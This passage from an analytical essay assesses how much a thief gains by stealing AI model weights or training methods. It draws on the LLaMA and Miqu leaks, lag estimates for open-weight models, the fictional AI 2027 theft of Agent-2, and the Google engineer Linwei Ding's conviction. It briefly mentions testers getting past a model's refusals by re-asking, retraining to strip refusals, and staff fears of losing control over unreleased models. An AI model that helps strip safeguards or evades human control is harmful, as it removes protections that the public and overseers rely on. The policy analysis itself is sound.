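The IAEA also does not depend on its threshold alone. Before the 1991 Gulf War the agency had reported no violations in Iraq, and inspectors then uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme. The problem was that safeguards in practice covered only the material and sites that governments had declared, not that the 8 kg figure was wrong. The agency afterwards put more effort into checking that declarations were complete as well as correct, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions both checks among the models for AI agreements. Checking completeness would be close to hopeless for a stolen model, because the thief could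 keep the file on a few portable drives. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed. But Baker had in mind AI development on thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a copied file.

### What a no-theft pledge could borrow

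The most useful part of the nuclear definition is that it depends on what the thief could do next, not on the price of the plutonium or the harm to its owner. A no-theft pledge could call a theft significant if, within a stated time, the thief might be able to use the stolen item for one of a short list of dangerous tasks that no openly available model could do. Negotiators could treat weights like plutonium metal, which is nearly ready to use, and training methods like low-enriched uranium, which needs months of further work. They could also copy the assumption that the thief has already made every other preparation, such as buying chips and hiring engineers, so that investigators would not have to establish how far along the thief really was.

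The 1977 experts also fixed their numbers before any dispute, so no government could choose a figure to suit the accused. For AI, governments could agree on the list of tasks and the tests for them, and let the comparison with open-weight models change as those models improve. This would avoid the IAEA's problem of having a number that is widely known to be out of date but can't be changed without renegotiating its budget.

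The experts offered approximate figures, which the agency uses to decide when to investigate. Critics say the plutonium figure is two to eight times too high, but inspectors have planned their work around it for almost half a century. An AI threshold could be just as approximate if crossing it led to an inquiry rather than immediate retaliation.

In the example of Countries A and B, such a threshold would miss the theft of the training method, which gave B the largest total advantage. If the only task on the list were finding dangerous software flaws without help, stealing the newest weights would count, but stealing the method would not, because open-weight models could do the task before B had put the method to use. Negotiators who want to cover such thefts will need a second test that measures how much a stolen method speeds up the thief's research.

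## Older models that leaked: LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024

Two leaks give a rough idea of how long a lost model keeps its advantage. Someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral spread under the name Miqu in 2024. The leakers had apparently received the files with permission. Neither leak was a theft by a state, and neither would have broken the 2015 pledge. But because the files were public, anyone could see what people built with them and when a better free model replaced them. Outsiders rarely learn these things after a secret theft.

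### LLaMA's escape from a research programme

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights). Researchers could apply to use the weights for non-commercial purposes, and Meta approved applicants case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files, and copies spread faster than Meta could get them taken down.

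LLaMA was not among the strongest models of its day. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later dropped the largest LLaMA from a comparison of American and Chinese models because it was probably not at the true frontier. LLaMA was attractive because it performed well for its size. Meta's researchers reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion, on most tests. Training the largest version took about a million hours of processor time, which the people who downloaded it did not have to pay for.

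Adapting the model was cheap. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Three days later, Stanford researchers presented Alpaca, which they made by retraining the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The data cost less than $500 and the computing less than $100. In a blind comparison, the students on the team preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. At the end of March a group of academics centred on Berkeley released Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA retrained for about $300 on roughly 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The group had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna scored 638 points, ChatGPT 693 and the original LLaMA 513.

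These were weak tests. The Vicuna team called its own non-scientific, and in May other Berkeley researchers found that models made this way copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. Both teams were the kind of academics Meta had meant to give access to, so they probably didn't need the leak. It mattered more to hobbyists, who could now follow the published recipes at home.

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They objected that Meta had distributed a powerful model with few protections and little sign of a serious risk assessment, when it should have expected the files to spread. They worried about fraud, malware and harassment. In one of their examples, LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son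 and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write.

Meta responded by opening its models further. On 18 July 2023, 137 days after the leak, it released Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. The largest version scored 68.9% on a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 63.4% for the largest LLaMA, so few people had reason to look for the leaked files after that.

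Zuckerberg defended open release in an essay a year later. He argued in part that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive and few technology companies could stop a capable spy service from stealing one. Meta has since moved away from that policy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the company's hesitation to release the weights of later models, and Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is closed.

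### Miqu, a customer's copy

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model named Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users noticed that it expected prompts in Mistral's format and that it was unusually good for a free model. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model.

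The leaked copy was compressed by rounding its weights to take up less memory, which usually reduces quality slightly. Mensch said Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, which was already free to download. Mistral had finished the main training in late September 2023, on the day it released its first open model and four months before the leak. Mensch did not demand the copy's removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

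Four weeks after the leak, Mistral released Mistral Large, a stronger model that customers could use only through Mistral's own service or Microsoft's. On 18 April Meta released Llama 3 with open weights. The 70-billion-parameter chat version scored about 82% on the same knowledge test, slightly above the 81% that Mistral had reported for Mistral Large. Within twelve weeks of the leak, anyone could download a model that did better on that test than the leaked model's paid successor.

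In both cases, the leaked model lost its advantage because a company released a better one for free. Whether a stolen model would lose value as quickly today depends on how far free models are behind the frontier and whether companies keep releasing them.

### How far free models trail now

The most widely cited measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many tests into one score. GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long ago the best model of any kind had been at about the level of that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

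"About that level" is a generous standard, because Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated comparisons on resampled test results. When Epoch required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average score difference was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch also warned that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

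A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap followed GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. The seven-month average is not directly comparable with the four months for open-weight models, because it covers an earlier period and uses a different test of catching up. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind. The charity credits distillation with much of the difference between that estimate and the actual gap.

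These two lags correspond to the two baselines in the example of Countries A and B, where the best free model was ahead of anything B had made itself. Nearly all of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. If China were the thief, the two baselines would be almost the same, except for any models Chinese companies keep private. They would be far apart for a country with no strong developers.

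The lag on hacking skills is at least as long. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking exercises and on simulated attacks against whole networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the exercises as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

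On 3 December, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Most measurements of this gap fall between three and seven months, and much of the variation comes from differences in method.

### Looking back and looking forward

All of these figures measure a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. An analyst who writes as scaling01 drew this distinction in a July 2026 newsletter. It matters for theft because the shelf life of a model stolen today is a forward-looking gap.

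When progress is steady, the backward-looking gap equals the time the free models need to catch up. In the example of Countries A and B, where every developer gains a point a month, the frontier passed the free models' score of 95 five months ago, and the free models will reach the frontier's score of 100 in five months. If a developer now releases a model that scores 106, the free models will need eleven months to catch up, but the backward-looking gap will still be five months.

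Something like this happened in April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that the short lag it had measured did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3, announced in July, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, measured by how long ago American models had reached its level. The newsletter also forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April announcement, depending on whether it used the trend for the fastest Chinese company or for the whole country.

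The forecast is one analyst's extrapolation, and it relies on an estimated ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview, which Epoch had not scored. Raschka's December count is a rough check on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached a score that the best closed models first reached around 1 September. By then Anthropic had been selling Claude Fable 5, which scores 160, for almost three months. If Raschka's ranking carries over to ECI, a free model has probably come close to Mythos Preview in general ability after about eight months, slightly sooner than the forecast.

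### How fast a stolen model loses its lead

Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Rounding that up to 15 gives 1.25 points a month. If free models trail the best models by four months and improve at the same rate, a top model stolen on the day of its release leads them by 5 points (4 × 1.25), and free models match it in four months. A three-month-old checkpoint leads by only 1.25 points, and free models match it in one month.

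The total advantage falls faster than the size or duration of the lead, because it depends on both. In the point-months used earlier, the new model is worth 5 × 4 ÷ 2, or 10, and the three-month-old checkpoint is worth 1.25 × 1 ÷ 2, or about 0.6, which is 94% less. A copy more than four months old is worth nothing on this measure.

The result depends heavily on the lag, so the table also uses the six months that Epoch found with its stricter test.

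| Age of the stolen copy | Free models 4 months behind | Free models 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| New on the day of the theft | Leads by 5 points, matched in 4 months | Leads by 7.5 points, matched in 6 months |
| 3 months | Leads by 1.25 points, matched in 1 month | Leads by 3.75 points, matched in 3 months |
| 6 months | No lead | No lead |

The six-month column probably gives the better estimate of the lead, because Epoch measured a gap of 8 points, which is much closer to 7.5 than to 5. In that column the older checkpoint is worth 5.6 point-months, a quarter as much as the new model, so it would be harder to dismiss.

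The calculation assumes steady progress, so it doesn't hold when a model jumps ahead. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, at an estimated 161, was about 9 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, one of the best free models, which scores about 152. A thief who stole Mythos Preview that month would have had nearly twice the lead shown in the four-month column, for about twice as long. A general slowdown would matter less. If the frontier gained only 6 points a year and free models stayed four months behind, the lead would shrink to 2 points but still last four months.

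It also assumes that companies keep giving away strong models promptly. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay hardly changes the calculation, but @IT reports that RedMonk found the gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights is growing, for increasingly commercial reasons. Alibaba already restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the free baseline would stop rising and a stolen model would keep its lead indefinitely. The thief's own country might still catch up, but outsiders would find that much harder to measure.

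Epoch AI notes that American export controls on chips could also lengthen the lag, because American companies are building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies can't yet match.

The thief is also assumed to take the model on its release date, although the developer has it earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so a thief inside the company could have gained six more weeks. Improving the model after the theft extends the thief's lead only if the thief uses something that users of free models lack, such as a very large supply of chips. LLaMA's users improved it for a few hundred dollars, but anyone can do the same to a free model.

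### When an old checkpoint still matters

One possible exception is a checkpoint that the developer saved before safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Such a checkpoint would not refuse a thief's requests. But users can retrain free models to stop refusing, and AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop software exploits without refusing.

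A missing safety stage therefore makes an old checkpoint significant only if the checkpoint is also better at the dangerous task than any free model. That could happen if the checkpoint contains hazardous material, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens, that the developer removed from later versions and that free models never had.

A model that the developer never released is a stronger exception. It may have a dangerous skill that free models lack, and rivals have had no version on sale to learn from. Investigators also can't look up its scores, so they would depend on the developer's own tests.

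Free models may lag further on some skills than they do overall. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on a version of ECI limited to hacking. If the general lag were four months, a five-month-old checkpoint would have no overall lead, but it might still be one or two months ahead in hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged GLM-5.2, the best free model for hacking when it came out, to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later found a wide gap for Kimi K3 as well, although it beat GLM-5.2.

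Even so, freely available models are already good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's research, includes an October 2026 report in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. An old checkpoint that could do no more than that would give a thief no new hacking ability.

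## Weights of an unreleased model: the theft of Agent-2 in the AI 2027 scenario

No public report appears to confirm that a state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and for details of their defences. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story, reports Khanna's warning that China could erase the American lead in AI with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights. It adds that few cases of weight theft are known.

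Google's threat researchers reported in September that spies and criminals both went after proprietary AI research and models more often in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Extortion gangs obtained some models from organisations in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media, and threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. Google's main example of state espionage was a Chinese-linked group that broke into North American research institutions and forwarded itself any email containing one of nearly 150 search terms. The group wanted information on AI as well as drones, military strategy and medicine, according to Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. Neither article describes a state obtaining a leading developer's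 weights.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models on 20 November. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. None of its five headline findings mentions stolen weights, but the report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there hasn't been one. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports that ten people at an AI security workshop in January 2025 estimated about a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. At an earlier workshop, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.

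### How the theft happens in the scenario

The most detailed public account of such a theft is fictional. It appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development until the end of 2027. Romeo Dean wrote his forecast as a supplement to it. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the scenario draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, the leading American developer is called OpenBrain and the leading Chinese developer is called DeepCent.

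Most of the scenario depends on a quantity called the AI research and development (R&D) progress multiplier. If a company's multiplier is 1.5, its researchers make as much progress in one week with AI as they would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run. It measures only progress from better algorithms, which make up about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from using more computing power.

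OpenBrain's first important research model, Agent-1, has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, and later versions reach 2. Its successor, Agent-2, reaches 3 in January 2027. Agent-2 builds and runs experiments almost as well as the best human experts, but it judges which experiments are worth running only as well as a below-average OpenBrain scientist. OpenBrain keeps it in-house, partly because it is dangerous and partly because the company prefers to use it for research. Only a small group of staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do.

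DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and by mid-2026 a collective of Chinese developers led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's share. Chinese leaders then have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model. Their hackers think they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. The leaders decide to wait, and the hackers steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

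An automated monitor detects the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage, and the United States and China reposition military forces around Taiwan. A thief who expects only one chance has good reason to wait for the most useful model, so the first state theft of frontier weights to become public could well be significant.

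Dean estimated both companies' multipliers before and after the theft. The last column divides OpenBrain's multiplier by DeepCent's.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 4 in the four months around the theft. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind OpenBrain, its multiplier in April would have been a little under 2, since OpenBrain only reached 2 in December. On these numbers, the theft roughly doubles the speed of DeepCent's research on algorithms.

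The theft hardly changes the ratio between the two companies' rates of progress, because OpenBrain speeds up too. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help it build Agent-3, and by August its researchers are progressing two and a half times as fast as DeepCent's. The gap later widens, partly because of American sabotage, which Dean expects to cut DeepCent's progress multiplier by 40% by December. Without sabotage on either side, OpenBrain would be progressing about three times as fast as DeepCent in December. Dean's estimates of hacking ability follow a similar pattern. He measures the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of work for a top five-person team. Between December and April, DeepCent's figure rises from 2 hours to 10 and OpenBrain's from 5 to 24.

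### How the scenario's numbers have held up

Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the scenario their best guess about one of many possible futures. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), but their median forecasts were somewhat later. That July they made their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. They wrote that events after 2026 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The February 2027 date for the theft was therefore early even by their own forecasts.

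Two of the scenario's assumptions about China can be compared with figures for late 2026. China's best models had scores that American models had reached about six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which is close to the six-month lag in the scenario. 80,000 Hours also estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If the two countries owned all the world's AI chips, China's share would be about 6%, half of what *AI 2027* gives it.

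### What the file gives the thief

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run and retrain the model out of the developer's sight. The thief still needs servers and software that work with the file, and in the scenario DeepCent scrambles to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee thinks a thief might remove a model's safeguards to get help with mass surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism. People can already do this to models that are free to download, so the significance of a theft depends on how capable the stolen model is without its safeguards. In the scenario, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once to find weaknesses faster than defenders can fix them. The US Defense Department considers this a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and a thief would get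 much of it on the first day.

According to Banerjee, a model's weights reveal its architecture (how its layers of calculation fit together) but little else about how the developer made it. They don't include the training data, the order of the training stages or the results of failed experiments. But if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, he says, a thief might get some of the company's secrets by asking the model for them. A commenter on his post doubted this, because developers probably don't put such material in the training data, and thought that the files stored with the weights might reveal more about the design.

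DeepCent's copy of Agent-2 would also start going out of date at once, because OpenBrain trains the model almost continuously and its weights change every day. DeepCent has the version from one day in February. By March, OpenBrain has three large data centres full of Agent-2 copies producing training data and two more updating the weights. To improve its copy at the same rate, DeepCent would need similar data, similar training tasks and about as many chips.

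DeepCent has more of this than an ordinary thief would, because in AI 2027 Chinese spies have been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years. But DeepCent is still short of chips. OpenBrain uses about 6 of the world's 38 gigawatts of AI power in 2026, or 16%, while DeepCent's collective has a little under 6% of the world's AI computing. Power and computing are not quite the same, but DeepCent seems to have a bit more than a third of OpenBrain's resources. If both companies devoted the same proportion of their chips to running the same model, OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies and DeepCent about 75,000.

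### Banerjee's argument that weights are worth little

Banerjee went through the reasons for stealing frontier weights and found several of them weak. He says he wrote the post in little more than an hour, but the argument is a useful test of the scenario.

Banerjee first considers a thief who wants money. Russia, for example, could not make a profit by selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, because OpenAI has far more chips and could serve customers more cheaply. If the stolen model was unreleased, OpenAI could release it and undercut the thief. The thief might instead sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts that buyers would find them worth much. Buyers would also struggle to sell access profitably, they would learn little about how to build models, and free models might be only a couple of months behind.

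Free models trail the frontier by closer to four to six months, so his last reason is weaker than he suggests. He also assumes that only countries racing to build general AI would buy the weights, but a government outside that race might just want a capable hacking tool.

His exception is a model that the developer uses internally and has not released. He imagines a future GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's AI research five times as fast. A state that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. He thinks the theft of an unreleased model might be worth much less without that effect on research.

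A developer would struggle to discover this kind of theft afterwards. Banerjee suggests that a company could train a model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase, then enter the phrase into another company's product if it suspected the product was a stolen copy. But the check only works if the thief lets outsiders use the model, and a state that wanted faster research would have no reason to do that.

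### How many months a thief gains

The size of the exception depends on the multiplier and on the thief's chips, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose the stolen model speeds up its owner's research on algorithms by a factor of *m*, compared with using the best free model. The thief has a share *s* of the owner's computing power and gets the same share of the benefit, so its own research on algorithms speeds up by a factor of 1 + *s*(*m* − 1). Algorithms account for half of all progress, so only half of that gain shows up in the thief's models. If the advantage lasts six months, until free models are as good, then:

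months gained = 6 × ½ × *s* × (*m* − 1) = 3*s*(*m* − 1)

A "month" here is a month of AI progress at the thief's normal pace. The table uses three values of *s*. The first is for a thief with as many chips as the owner, the second (about three-eighths) is for DeepCent in the scenario, and the third (one-eighth) is closer to the real balance. The third value is based on 80,000 Hours' ratio of 16 to 1 between American and Chinese computing power, and assumes that a leading American company has a quarter of American AI chips and that China gives half of its own to one developer.

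| Research multiplier | Same computing as the owner | Three-eighths | One-eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 2 | 3 months | 1.1 months | 11 days |
| 5 | 12 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |

Banerjee is right about research when the multiplier is 1.1, since even a thief with as many chips as the owner gains little more than a week. With a multiplier of 5, the same thief could gain a year. Agent-2 belongs in the middle row because its multiplier of 3 is about twice the 1.5 that DeepCent could reach without it.

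The calculation may underestimate how much thieves with few chips gain. The first thousand copies of an AI researcher probably help more than the hundredth thousand, as Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume. In their scenario, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer only quadruple the pace of research, because other steps limit it. Dean's figures for April 2027 give DeepCent three-quarters of OpenBrain's gain from AI research (a multiplier of 4 compared with 5) with perhaps three-eighths of the computing power. In that case, DeepCent would gain 9 months with a multiplier of 5, twice the figure in the table.

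Other simplifications could make the estimate too high or too low. If the thief needed two months to get the model running well, it would lose a third of the gain. But the gain wouldn't stop after six months, because the thief would use its faster research to build better models, which would speed up its research again.

The owner still has its copy, though, and runs it on more chips than the thief has. Suppose the multiplier is 5, the thief has three-eighths of the owner's computing power, and it starts six months behind. Over the next six months, the owner makes as much progress as would normally take 18 months. The thief makes 10.5 months' worth, compared with 6 if it had stolen nothing. The theft would therefore cut the owner's lead by a quarter, from six months to 4.5.

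The 4.5-month estimate assumes that the thief uses the stolen model only as a research assistant while it continues developing its own, less advanced models. If the thief can instead improve the stolen model as well as the owner does, it starts level with the owner rather than six months behind, and after six months it trails by only 2.5 months. Whether it can do this depends mostly on whether it also has the training methods. Stealing the weights and training methods together could therefore do much more damage than stealing either alone, and investigators who judged each theft separately would underestimate the total.

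### Where the models of 2026 fall

According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Anthropic was still keeping Claude Mythos Preview out of general release in November 2026. The model only partly fits Banerjee's exception, because its known danger is hacking, while the reason he gives for stealing an unreleased model is to speed up AI research.

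A thief who wanted Mythos Preview for hacking would still gain a great deal, and the gain may last longer now that Chinese developers have begun to limit their own models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut back the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. If this continues, free models could fall further behind in hacking even if their general lag stays the same.

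There is less evidence on research speed. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its research pace. Dean expected the leading company to reach a multiplier of 2 by December 2026, so the scenario looks somewhat ahead of events on this point. With a multiplier between 1.1 and 2, a thief with an eighth of the owner's chips would gain one to eleven days.

Anthropic and OpenAI also measure how much of their research AI now does, but it is easy to read too much into that share. If AI did half the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take half as long, which is a multiplier of 2. By the same reasoning, a multiplier of 1.1 needs AI to do about 9% of the work, and a multiplier of 5 needs 80%. These are the best cases, because AI takes time to do its share and people have to check the results. AI may also run extra experiments that nobody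 would otherwise have done, which raises its share of the work without speeding up the original project.

The strongest hint that multipliers may be higher inside the companies came on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen people had told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and that AI research is among the areas of rapid improvement. None of these accounts gives a figure for how much faster the models make research, and the sources mainly worried about losing control of the models.

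Their worries could still make theft more serious. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even when that costs it money, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The longer companies keep their best models in-house, the longer a thief would have something nobody can buy or download. The companies seem aware of the risk. To strengthen security, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model, Business Today reported.

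On the public evidence, the theft of an unreleased model in late 2026 would matter mainly for hacking. Research could quickly become the bigger concern, since in Dean's account OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 2 to 5 in four months. But the effect on research would be much harder to prove. An evaluator can measure hacking skills by testing the developer's own copy. To estimate a model's effect on research, the evaluator would need the company's internal records from before and after its staff started using the model, which include some of its most sensitive information, and would have to work out what else had changed in the meantime.

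## Algorithmic secrets: the case of the Google engineer Linwei Ding

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few secured servers, but the know-how for building models is spread across code, design documents, chat messages and engineers' memories, so an employee can take it a little at a time. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, copied confidential files for almost a year while he pursued opportunities in Chinese start-ups. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge has since thrown out the espionage convictions, and both Ding and the Justice Department are appealing.

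### What Ding copied

Ding worked on the software that helps thousands of chips in Google's data centres run AI programs efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential material on the hardware and software. He copied the contents of Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection, although Google logged transfers out of its network. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates the first of these uploads to 21 May 2022 and the last to 2 May 2023.

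Published totals of what he took differ because prosecutors found more and switched from counting files to counting pages. The first indictment, in March 2024, charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports more than 500 files at first, more than 1,000 unique files in the later indictment, and more than 2,000 pages in the trial evidence. The jury had to rule on only 105 documents, which prosecutors sorted into seven categories of trade secret.

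Nearly all of the stolen material concerned chips and data centres. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs, its own AI chips), its systems built on graphics processors, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a network card that speeds up traffic between machines. Neither document accuses Ding of taking the weights of Google's Gemini model or the recipe for training it.

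Prosecutors said Ding wanted the files for a career in China. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. According to a company document he circulated that November, Zhisuan had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and had only to "replicate and upgrade it". In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

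Google noticed nothing until 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. Less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer. On 29 December, after learning that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, Google searched his network history and found the original uploads, nineteen months after the first one. Paul Nitze's test for arms control was whether a violation would be detected in time to deny the violator its benefit. Google had extensive monitoring and still took nineteen months to catch an employee who had permission to read the files he uploaded.

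### A verdict that turned on dates

American law has two offences for this kind of theft. Section 1832 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to take a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years per count. Section 1831, on economic espionage, applies when the thief acts "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit" a foreign government, or an agent or body it controls. The maximum sentence is fifteen years.

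Prosecutors don't have to prove the size of the benefit for either offence. They have to show that the information was a trade secret, which means that it had some economic value because others didn't know it and that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. The amount of that value doesn't matter, and nobody needs to have benefited yet. Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had organised the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Chhabria rejected both arguments, Courthouse News reported.

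The jury found Ding guilty on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In June Chhabria refused him a new trial but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved an intent to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the trade-secret convictions stand.

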